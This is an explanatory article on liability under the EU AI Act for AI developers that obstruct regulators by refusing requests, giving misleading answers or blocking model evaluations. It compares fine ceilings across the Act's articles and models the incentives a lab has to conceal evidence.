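# Liability for obstructing AI regulators: fines for refused requests, misleading answers and blocked model evaluations

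## What counts as obstructing an AI regulator, and who can punish it

Obstructing a regulator means ignoring its questions, answering them falsely or only in part, or keeping its testers away from the product. For companies that develop the most capable AI models, the main law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine such a company for obstruction even if its model complies with the rules.

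The example lab is an invented company that develops a large AI model, sells access to it in Europe and had worldwide sales of €20 billion last year. The Commission writes to ask for the results of the lab's pre-release safety tests. The lab has them. Most are good, but in a few trials the model gave real help with a cyberattack, and the lab fixed the problem before launch.

The lab could send everything. It could also refuse, perhaps because its lawyers find the request too broad, or miss the deadline without deciding to refuse. It could send the good results and leave out the bad trials, which would make the answer misleading even though every number in it is accurate. Or it could answer in full but, when the Commission asks to test the model, provide access too slow or too restricted for the testers to do their work. The Commission could fine the lab for any of these failures, even if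 the model is perfectly safe, by up to 3% of a year's sales, or €600 million.

Regulators of medicines, vehicles, aircraft and competition have comparable rules on obstruction, as do some US states for developers of frontier AI. In July 2026, the European Commission formally accused the operator of the shopping site Temu of failing to cooperate with an inspection under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

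### Substantive and procedural infringements

A substantive infringement is a breach of the rules that the regulator is checking, such as failing to assess a model's risks. A procedural infringement is a breach of the duty to cooperate while the regulator checks. A company can commit either one without the other:

| What the example lab did | Substantive infringement | Procedural infringement |
|---|---|---|
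| Tested the model properly and sent the results | No | No |
| Tested the model properly and never replied | No | Yes |
| Skipped the tests and admitted it | Yes | No |
| Skipped the tests and sent made-up results | Yes | Yes |

In the European Commission's text of *Article 101* of the AI Act, there are four grounds for fining a company over its model:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
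- failing to comply with a request for a document or for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing the model;
- failing to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

Any one of these grounds is enough if the Commission finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless omission can count as well as a planned one. Silence can also count, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fining cases, refers to these grounds as "acts and omissions".

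Withholding information and blocking access are clearly procedural infringements. Ignoring a requested measure is harder to classify, since the measure concerns the model and its risks. It still belongs with the procedural infringements, because the company's offence is disregarding the Commission's request, and the Commission does not have to wait for the risk to cause harm.

The first ground also covers more than substantive breaches, because Article 53(3), itself a provision of the Act, obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to "cooperate as necessary" with the authorities. If the example lab gave access to its model but declined to explain how to operate it, the Commission might struggle to call this a failure to give access. On the wording of the Act, it could try to rely on the general duty to cooperate instead.

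### What the lab must document and do

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition with the latest changes. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act treats the model separately from the AI systems that people build on it, such as a chatbot or a coding tool.

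The company answerable for a model is its provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or paid. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the Commission may write to that representative instead of the provider.

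The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains the duties of all these providers. They must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, covering how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and supply it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
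- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Because of the documentation duty, the example lab cannot treat the letter's request for test results as a demand to produce something new. It should already have the results on file for this purpose. If no such file exists and the lab says so, its answer is honest, but it also admits a substantive infringement.

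Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform companies that build on the model. The exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk class. Open-source providers must still cooperate with the Commission, though they may have fewer documents to send.

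The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may classify other models as models with systemic risk on its own initiative.

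Article 55 also requires the provider of a model in this class to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The risks the Commission has in mind include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The example lab's model is in this class, so the Commission can expect the lab to have run safety tests.

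### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate security. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments drawn up under Article 56, provides working answers. A provider that follows the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

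Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta is the most prominent provider that has not, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Signing does not change the duty to answer a request, but it may affect how often a company receives one. Christoph writes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests and to supply more detail. Each request is another chance to miss a deadline or give a wrong answer, so a company that has not signed probably runs a somewhat higher risk of a procedural infringement, even if its models are just as safe. If the Commission fines a company, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

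### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3, references in the Act to the AI Office mean the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. In practice, the Office's staff run the inquiry and the Commission adopts the fine, which the provider can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

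National authorities therefore cannot fine the example lab for breaches of its duties as a model provider, but they can prompt an inquiry. If an authority investigating a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, cannot get the information it needs about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has at most 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. Companies that build on a model can also file complaints about its provider, and the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the regulators, can send the Office an alert about a dangerous model.

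Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Office can request documents and information. If these are insufficient, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or through outside experts. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. Under Article 93, it can request measures, up to a recall of the model.

The European Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office regards technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may turn to its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. This makes it a little unclear when obstruction begins. A lab that stays vague in a dialogue has not failed to comply with a request, because it has not yet received one. A lab that tells the Office something false is at greater risk, because Article 101 covers supplying misleading information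 and does not expressly limit that offence to replies to a formal request.

The Office also supervises some AI systems. The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and its full announcement assigns to the Office the systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model, along with systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The example lab would therefore face the same regulator over its model and the chatbot built on it, but under different articles of the Act.

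The Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Christoph describes the unit responsible for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission must review by August 2028 whether the Office's powers and resources are sufficient. A regulator with few staff depends more on companies answering truthfully the first time, because it has less capacity to get information in other ways.

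### Fines, periodic penalty payments and turnover

A fine punishes past conduct. If the example lab ignores a request for two months and then answers, the Commission can still fine it for those two months. A periodic penalty payment targets future conduct. The regulator sets a date, and only a company that hasn't complied by then owes a further sum for each day until it does.

Article 75c of the Act now expressly allows the AI Office to impose periodic penalty payments in cases about AI systems. The sentence setting the cap is awkwardly drafted, but its natural reading allows up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for the example lab. Article 101, which covers models, mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists what the Commission must weigh in setting an amount, but it does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them.

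Turnover is a company's total sales revenue before costs. The AI Act uses worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so the example lab's sales in Asia and America count as much as its sales in Europe. Profit does not affect the maximum fine. If a lab took in €20 billion and spent €25 billion on chips and salaries, it would have lost €5 billion, but its maximum fine would still be €600 million.

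### When the duties and the powers began

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) notes in *Safer and more transparent AI*. Providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and impose fines did not apply until 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore could not enforce those duties for a year, as Soares describes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office could ask questions during that year, but it could not make a formal request or impose a fine for failing to comply with one.

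Shortly before the powers began, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the regulation to 8 July, its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028. It also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, including periodic penalty payments. It did not postpone enforcement against model providers or change the four grounds in Article 101.

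The Commission's detailed rules for evaluations and fining cases took effect on 10 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The provision refers to the Act's obligations in general and does not separate the duty to document a model from the duty to answer questions about it, so a provider might argue that it need not answer questions about an older model until then. The text gives this argument some support, but relying on it would be risky because Article 91 contains no exception for older models.

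## Why non-cooperation is a separate offence

The Commission can test a model from outside, but most of the evidence about how a company assessed the model's risks is inside the company. Outsiders can't see the example lab's bad trials or know that it skipped a test it should have run. If hiding such evidence carried no extra penalty, companies with damaging evidence would often hide it, and the Commission would mainly catch companies that were honest or careless.

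Even if a lab's model is safe, the Commission cannot distinguish the lab's refusal to answer from a guilty company's until it has seen the documents. If innocent companies could refuse without penalty, guilty companies could too.

The EU courts have accepted this reasoning in competition law. In May 2006, Commission inspectors sealed a room overnight at the German energy company E.ON Energie and later found the seal broken. The Commission fined the company €38 million because "it cannot pay off" for a company to break a seal during an inspection (quoted in Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*, 2011). The Court of Justice of the European Union (2012) upheld the fine.

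### When hiding evidence pays

Suppose that the example lab has failed to assess a risk properly and knows it. The Commission now asks for the relevant documents. The lab's choice depends on five quantities:

- F is the fine for the breach itself, the substantive infringement.
- p is the probability that the Commission imposes F if the lab cooperates.
- q is the probability that the Commission imposes F if the lab conceals the evidence.
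- r is the probability that the Commission detects the concealment.
- O is the fine for the concealment, the procedural infringement.

If the lab cooperates, its expected cost (the fine multiplied by its probability) is pF. If it conceals, its expected cost is qF + rO, because it faces a smaller risk of the first fine and a new risk of the second. Concealment is therefore cheaper when:

(p − q)F > rO

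If the lab's maximum fine F is €600 million and, for illustration, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and r = 0.8, concealment reduces the expected substantive fine from €300 million to €60 million. The expected obstruction fine, 0.8 × O, outweighs this €240 million saving only if O exceeds €300 million.

| Fine for concealment | Expected cost of cooperating | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
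| None | €300 million | €60 million | Conceal |
| 1% of turnover (€200 million) | €300 million | €220 million | Conceal |
| 3% of turnover (€600 million) | €300 million | €540 million | Cooperate |

The ceiling on fines for obstruction is 1% in EU competition law and 3% in the AI Act. In this example, a 1% fine would not deter concealment even if the Commission detected every case, because the €200 million fine is less than the €240 million saved.

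The fine for concealment also affects whether the lab skips the safety tests at all. Without it, skipping the tests and hiding it has an expected cost of €60 million, so a lab that cares only about money will skip any tests that cost more than that. With a €600 million fine, the lab's cheapest option after skipping the tests is to cooperate, at an expected cost of €300 million, so it will skip only tests that cost more than €300 million.

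### How much depends on the numbers

The calculation assumes that the lab can estimate the probabilities and cares only about expected fines. A real lab would also consider bad publicity, legal fees and the risk of exposing trade secrets. The calculation also assumes that the Commission can impose both fines if it proves both infringements, and that it always imposes the maximum.

That last assumption is the least realistic. The Commission fined the Czech company EPH €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection, in a case that came before the EU's lower court, the General Court (2014). EPH's turnover was €990.7 million, so the fine was about a quarter of the maximum of 1% of turnover.

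If the Commission reduced both fines by the same proportion, the lab's choice would not change, because O would still be more than half of F. But if the Commission imposed the full €600 million for the breach and only a quarter of the maximum, €150 million, for the concealment, concealing would have an expected cost of €180 million and would pay again.

E.ON's fine looks low by this standard. It was about 0.14% of turnover, which the Court of Justice judged not to be excessive, partly because the Commission could have imposed 10% if it had proved anticompetitive practices. Yet a company expecting the full 10% fine would gain from breaking a seal if doing so cut the probability of that fine by more than 1.4 percentage points, even if the inspectors were certain to notice.

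The probability of detection, r, varies with the kind of obstruction. The Commission will always notice an unanswered letter, but it may not notice a misleading answer. If it would detect only three misleading answers in ten, O would have to exceed €800 million to deter the example lab, which is more than the AI Act allows. The maximum fine no longer deters the lab once r falls below 0.4. The 3% ceiling is therefore more than high enough to deter labs from ignoring requests, but it may be too low to deter misleading answers that are hard to detect.

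### Alternatives to a separate offence

If the EU had instead relied on a heavier substantive fine, labs would have had more to gain from concealment. Doubling F for everyone, for example, would increase the amount the lab saves by concealment from €240 million to €480 million. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a state can save on enforcement by imposing very high fines on the few offenders it catches. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Nussim and Tabbach's *Deterrence and avoidance* (2009) found that heavier punishment can lead to more offending.

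The Commission could also reserve the heavier fine for companies that concealed evidence. A company would pay that fine only if the Commission still found the breach, which in the example happens one time in ten. To make concealment as costly as cooperation, the fine would have to be €3 billion, which is five times the present maximum and 15% of the lab's turnover.

Another alternative is an adverse inference, in which the decision-maker assumes that missing evidence would have harmed the company's case. Suppose again that the Commission detects eight concealments in ten, and that it draws this inference each time. Companies would still gain by hiding documents unless the Commission established the breach in more than 60% of the cases where it detected concealment, compared with the 50% it would have established with the documents.

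A court can go further and reverse the burden of proof. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes a Florida lawsuit in which the investment bank Morgan Stanley, accused of helping a fraud, failed to produce its emails. The judge first required the bank to prove that it had not helped. When the bank continued to withhold documents, the judge ordered the jury to accept that it had helped the fraud. *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof* (Mungan, 2018) gives some theoretical support for making proof easier. It found that when offenders can hide, the best standard of proof is lower than "more likely than not".

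These methods have a serious drawback when applied to AI. It is hard to prove that nobody overlooked a risk in a new model, so a lab that withheld documents for some other reason could be fined for a breach it never committed. The methods also work only once the regulator has alleged a breach that it can infer from silence. A separate offence applies from the first request, including when the Commission sends routine questions to dozens of companies before alleging any breach.

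Periodic penalty payments work better against silence. At €2.7 million a day, the example lab would take almost three months to lose the €240 million it hoped to save. But the lab could wait several weeks and then comply, paying relatively little for the delay. Such payments are also useless against a false answer that the Commission believes, since it would have no reason to start them. They are a good addition to a fine for obstruction but cannot replace it.

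### Hiding the concealment

The most serious economic criticism of the separate offence is that it gives companies a reason to hide their cover-ups too. Sanchirico argues that punishing any activity, including a cover-up, encourages those who still do it to try harder not to get caught. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then lied to a trial jury about having lied.

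In the example, each percentage point the lab cuts from the probability of detection saves it €2 million in expected fines if the fine for concealment is €200 million, and €6 million if it is €600 million. The higher fine therefore gives a lab that has left the bad trials out of its answer a stronger reason to delete the logs as well. Tabbach and Nussim (2011), in *Controlling Avoidance*, concluded that punishing efforts to avoid detection afterwards may increase both concealment and the original offence. They suggest that liability for advisers who help, such as lawyers and accountants, may work better. Article 101 provides for fines only on the provider.

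This criticism has considerable force when a lab gives false answers, which the Commission may never discover, but little when a lab refuses to reply, which it cannot hide.

Sanchirico's remedy is to make concealment less effective. For example, investigators can question witnesses without letting them consult notes, or give employees a reason to keep copies of documents that their employer wants to destroy. In AI regulation, the nearest equivalent is for the Commission to run its own tests on the model. If testing raised q from 0.1 to 0.4, concealment would save the example lab only €60 million, and a fine of just over €75 million would deter it.

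The European Commission's implementing regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

Testing cannot fully replace the fine, because testers need the lab to give them access. Sanchirico proposes relying less on penalties for obstruction, not abolishing them.

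Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* offers an argument for tolerating some concealment, which is that the money offenders spend on it may punish them more cheaply than prison would. This has little relevance to Article 101, which imposes fines, not imprisonment. Tabbach also says that the argument does not make punishing concealment undesirable.

### Rewarding companies that confess

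A regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing the fine for companies that report their own breaches. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that offenders will confess if the certain fine for confessing is no higher than the expected fine for staying silent. The regulator then saves the cost of investigating them.

A discount for confessing works better when concealment is a separate offence. If concealment carried no fine, the example lab could expect to lose only €60 million by hiding its breach, so the Commission would have to offer a 90% discount to persuade it to confess. With a €600 million fine for concealment, the lab's best alternative to confessing would be to hand over the documents and see whether the Commission could prove a breach, at an expected cost of €300 million. A 50% discount would then be enough. Kaplow and Shavell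 note that US law often punishes failure to report separately from the underlying violation. For instance, a company that does not report a release of hazardous substances can face penalties on top of those for the release.

Later work found two weaknesses in self-reporting. Companies differ in how well they can hide a breach, so a discount large enough to persuade the companies best at hiding breaches to report them is larger than the rest need. Companies may also confess to something small to distract from something large. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for why the violations that companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency were disproportionately minor. The AI Act partly addresses the second weakness, because a company that omits the larger problem from its reply to a Commission request may commit a procedural infringement.

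### Costs for companies with nothing to hide

Article 101 punishes incomplete answers but not excessive ones, so a cautious lab might send two million documents when two thousand would do. The lab would pay to collect them, and the AI Office's small staff would have to find the important ones. A dishonest lab could do the same deliberately, to hide trials with bad results.

The best remedy is for the Commission to ask precise questions, so that companies know what they can safely leave out. The implementing regulation requires companies to reply succinctly and clearly to preliminary findings, but that rule does not cover replies to the first request. For now, labs probably run less risk by sending too much than too little.

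The offence could also discourage companies from volunteering information. An engineer who tells the AI Office about a strange early result may help it spot a danger, but the result may later prove wrong. Since the offence may cover informal statements like this, the company's lawyers might prefer the engineer to say nothing unless the law requires a report.

A lab that labels such a result as provisional and corrects it promptly has a good argument that it was not negligent and misled nobody, but the Act does not guarantee that this argument will succeed. The Commission could reduce the problem by announcing that it will not fine companies for voluntary statements that they correct promptly.

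Another objection is that the Commission can punish mistakes that did no harm. In the EPH case, inspectors told the head of IT to block four email accounts, but a subordinate reset the password of one at its user's request. EPH had also deliberately diverted another person's emails, but it described its conduct as "mere inadvertence". The General Court rejected that defence for the reset password and held that the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had altered or deleted emails. In the E.ON case, according to the Court of Justice, the lower court likewise considered it irrelevant that nobody could tell whether documents were missing. It also held that negligence did not justify a smaller fine.

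If the offence required proof of harm, the companies that removed evidence most thoroughly would be the hardest to punish. But fining honest mistakes also weakens deterrence. If e is the probability that the Commission fines a cooperative lab for a mistake, concealment pays when (p − q)F > (r − e)O. With e = 0.1, the fine needed to deter the example lab rises from €300 million to about €343 million. With e = 0.4, even the €600 million maximum would only make concealment and cooperation equally costly.

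The Commission can limit this effect by imposing much smaller fines for small mistakes. Article 101 supports this approach because it requires fines to be proportionate and to reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

Finally, a regulator that can punish refusals might send broad requests to companies it does not suspect of anything, in the hope of finding a breach. Supervision requires some of this, since the Commission cannot wait for evidence of a problem that only the company can see. But searching through years of internal messages is different from asking for safety tests.

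The AI Act requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request and specify the information it wants. Under the implementing regulation, a decision demanding access to a model must specify the components and conditions, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". These limits are fairly loose, because the same regulation allows the Commission to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. A limited privilege against self-incrimination may also protect some answers. A company needs to be able to rely on these protections without risking 3% of its turnover if its lawyers are wrong, so the Commission should fine a company much less for refusing openly and in good faith than for hiding evidence.

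## Which EU rule applies, and what the maximum fine is

The AI Act contains three sets of rules on obstruction, and the maximum fine differs between them. A company can usually tell which set applies from what the regulator is asking about:

1. If the request concerns a general-purpose model, Article 101 applies and the Commission can fine the model's provider.
2. If it concerns an AI system, such as a chatbot, that runs on a model from the same corporate group, the AI Office usually supervises the system under Articles 75, 75a and 75c. The same articles cover AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.
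3. If it concerns any other AI system, a national authority supervises it, and the fines come from Article 99 and national law.

The AI Office must state the legal basis of each request, so the company can use the request letter to check its conclusion about which rule applies. A request about a model should cite Article 91, and a request about a system should cite Article 75a.

| Conduct | Models (Article 101) | Systems under the AI Office (Article 75c) | Other systems (Article 99) |
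|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a binding request or blocking access | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | Depends on the duty and the country |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Ignoring an order to correct a problem | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | Depends on the duty and the country |
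| Continuing to delay | No clear power to impose daily payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day | Depends on the country |

The percentages are of annual worldwide turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage, except for smaller companies under Articles 75c and 99.

### Models

Under Article 101 the Commission "may" fine a provider, so it can choose not to fine a minor failure. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, for which 3% would be less. A new lab with a powerful model and no sales could still face a fine of up to €15 million.

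Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small companies, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, the law firm's copy of the text before the July amendments, small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is lower. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. The lower limit also applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A start-up with sales of €10 million could face a fine of up to €15 million for ignoring questions about its model, but only up to €300,000 for defying a decision about its chatbot.

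In Article 101, the words "intentionally or negligently" come before the list of grounds, so they apply to all four. If a hidden software fault corrupted one of the example lab's test results, the lab has a defence if careful checking would not have revealed the fault, but probably not if nobody checked. Article 99 mentions intent and negligence only among the factors for deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. A court might still require fault under Article 99, but a company accused under Article 101 can rely on the text.

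One ground for a fine is infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act. That ground does not list the provisions, so it may cover the general duty to cooperate.

Supplying information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" is a ground for a fine. Any one of the three is enough, so a prompt but incomplete reply can lead to a fine, just as failing to reply can.

The fine for failing to comply with a measure applies only if the Commission requested the measure under Article 93. Informal advice from the AI Office to delay a launch would not count.

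The rule on fines for denied access refers to access "with a view to conducting an evaluation", so the Commission does not have to show that the evaluation began or would have found a problem.

The 3% ceiling applies to all four grounds. Writing for the legal site Lawfare in May 2026, Christoph gave the maximum for ignoring an information request or denying access as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 does not support that figure, and the Omnibus did not amend Article 101, so the figure was already wrong in May. It matches Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities.

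### False statements outside a formal request

It is unclear whether Article 101 allows fines for false information volunteered without a formal request. The ground on information cites Article 91 for failure to comply with a request, but does not cite it again after the comma, where it adds "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

The wording of Article 101 favours a broad reading. Articles 75c and 99(5) punish false information only when a company gives it "in reply to a request". Article 101 contains no such limit, although the legislators could have used the same phrase there.

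There are also reasons to read the penalty narrowly. The European Commission's text of Article 91 requires each request to warn the provider about the Article 101 fines for false information, which suggests that those fines are for false replies. A company can also argue that courts should not extend an ambiguous penalty to its disadvantage.

The disagreement has limited practical effect because many false statements would also breach another duty. If the example lab lied in a report of a serious incident, it would have failed to report the incident properly, and the Commission could fine it on the ground that covers breaches of the Act itself. The disagreement matters mainly for false statements in informal dialogue, in information that a company volunteers, and in its defence in a fining case.

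Oddly, the European Commission's implementing regulation requires a company's written reply to preliminary findings to be correct, complete and not misleading, but attaches no fine to this duty. On the narrow reading, if a lab lied in its reply, when it already knows what the Commission suspects, the Commission would have to rely on the general duty to cooperate. This is a good reason to prefer the broad reading.

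No court has settled whether informal conversations are exempt, so a lab would be unwise to assume they are. The Commission can avoid most of the argument by asking the lab to confirm important statements in reply to a formal request.

Article 91 also leaves another gap by requiring the Commission to warn about fines for false answers but not for failing to answer. A lab that ignored a request might argue that it was never warned. This defence is weak, because Article 91 also obliges the provider to supply the information and Article 101 expressly penalises failure to comply.

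### Daily payments for models

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing but otherwise deals only with fines. It sets no daily maximum or starting date for these payments, and its clause giving the Court of Justice the power to review decisions "fixing a fine" does not mention them.

The implementing regulation repeats the phrase several times in its rules on limitation periods, the deadlines for imposing and collecting penalties. But the Commission adopted this regulation to set out the procedure for decisions under Article 101, and it cannot use procedural rules to give itself a penalty that the Act does not contain.

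Article 75c, which the legislators added in July 2026, expressly grants a power to impose daily payments. It lists the conduct that the payments can be used to enforce, caps them and provides for court review. But the legislators wrote these rules for AI systems and did not amend Article 101. The better view is therefore that the Commission cannot impose daily payments on a company in its role as a model provider.

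This weakens the Commission's position against a lab that stalls. A longer refusal can justify a higher fine, but the ceiling is €600 million whether the lab stays silent for two months or two years. The Commission could send a new request and treat each missed deadline as a separate infringement. The lab would reply that it had committed a single continuing infringement.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a fining case. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, so an unanswered letter would not normally be enough.

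### AI systems under the AI Office

The European Commission's text of *Article 75* makes the AI Office the only supervisor of its two groups of AI systems. When the Office checks whether a system and its model have the same developer, it treats companies in the same undertaking as one. In EU law, an undertaking is a business that may include a parent company and its subsidiaries, so a lab cannot move supervision of its chatbot to a national authority by putting the chatbot in a separate subsidiary.

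Exceptions apply to systems related to products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. If the example lab built a safety system for a power grid on its own model, a national authority would supervise that system.

The Commission designates which platforms and search engines count as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) gives Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search as examples of services whose AI features now come under the AI Office.

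The Office supervises the providers of all these systems. It supervises a deployer, meaning a company that uses a system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. A hospital that uses the example lab's chatbot would answer to a national authority for its own conduct.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets the Office ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a decision, which it can challenge in the Court of Justice. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, the member states' governments added this distinction while negotiating the Omnibus. Article 91 contains no equivalent for models, and a provider must comply with any request made under it.

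The rules on simple requests do not quite match. The letter must warn the company about fines for "incorrect or misleading" information, but Article 75c also allows fines for incomplete information in reply to any request. If the example lab answers three of the five questions in a simple request and says it is leaving out the other two, fining it would make little sense, since it could lawfully have answered none. If it hides the omission, the reply may be misleading anyway. The sensible reading is that a company should be fined for an incomplete answer to a simple request only when the answer is misleading.

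### Inspections and document retention

For AI systems, the Office can also inspect a company remotely or at its premises in the EU. Its officials can examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or documents during the inspection. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials and may call the police. The National Law Review compares the Office's new powers to those of European competition regulators.

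Some countries require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge can check that the planned use of force or other coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

The example lab might have a sales office in Dublin and keep its engineers and servers in California. The Office could enter the Dublin premises but not the Californian ones. Article 75a covers data on any medium, so officials might ask staff in Dublin to open files accessible from that office. Disputes are likely over how far this power extends to servers outside the EU.

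The Office can also order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it, or to keep all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. Many companies delete logs automatically. If the lab received a retention order and left its deletion software running, it could be fined up to 3% of turnover, even if nobody intended to destroy evidence.

Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to inspect premises or order a model provider to retain documents. But the Office may use information from an inspection under Article 75a for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include enforcing the duties of model providers. An inspection about the lab's chatbot could therefore produce evidence against the lab under Article 101. The lab could object if the Office carried out the chatbot inspection merely to search for documents about the model.

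### Why a false answer can cost less than a refusal

Under *Article 75c*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that does not comply with a decision about an AI system faces the 3% maximum fine and may also have to make daily payments. The maximum is 1% if the company gives false information in response to the decision.

Suppose the example lab has evidence that its chatbot breaches the Act. As before, the chance of a fine for the breach is 50% if the lab cooperates and 10% if it withholds the evidence, and the Office detects 80% of false answers. It detects every refusal. The table assumes that every fine is the maximum. The last column applies if the breach is a practice the Act prohibits, for which the maximum fine is 7% of turnover. Since 2 December 2026, those practices have included generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

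| What the lab does | Expected fines for an ordinary breach | Expected fines for a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | €300 million | €700 million |
| Answers falsely | €220 million | €300 million |
| Refuses openly | €660 million, plus daily payments | €740 million, plus daily payments |

A lab that cared only about fines would lie in both cases, and it would have a much stronger incentive to do so for the more serious breach. The heavy penalty for refusal effectively deters companies from staying silent, but it makes lying more attractive to a company that has already decided to withhold the evidence.

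The same problem arises with partial answers. A lab that sends forty documents and openly withholds ten has failed to comply with the decision and risks a fine of up to 3%. If it instead implies that the forty are all it has, it has given incomplete and misleading information, and the maximum fine is 1%. The law should treat the open refusal more leniently, because the Office knows what is missing and can pursue it.

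Article 75c deals separately with false information and assigns it to the lower ceiling. The Office could argue that a false answer to a decision also fails to comply with that decision, which would bring it under the 3% ceiling. This is reasonable in ordinary language, since a company that must supply test results has not done so by inventing them. But a company would have a good chance of defeating the argument, because if every false answer to a decision counted as non-compliance, the separate rule on false information would have little effect except on simple requests.

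The Office can impose a small fine on a company that refuses openly because of a real legal doubt, and a fine near the maximum on one that lies. Under Article 99(7), which also applies here, it can consider losses the company avoided through the infringement and how far the company cooperated. But it still cannot exceed 1% for the false answer. The legislators could solve this problem by applying the 3% ceiling to false answers as well, as Article 101 already does for models.

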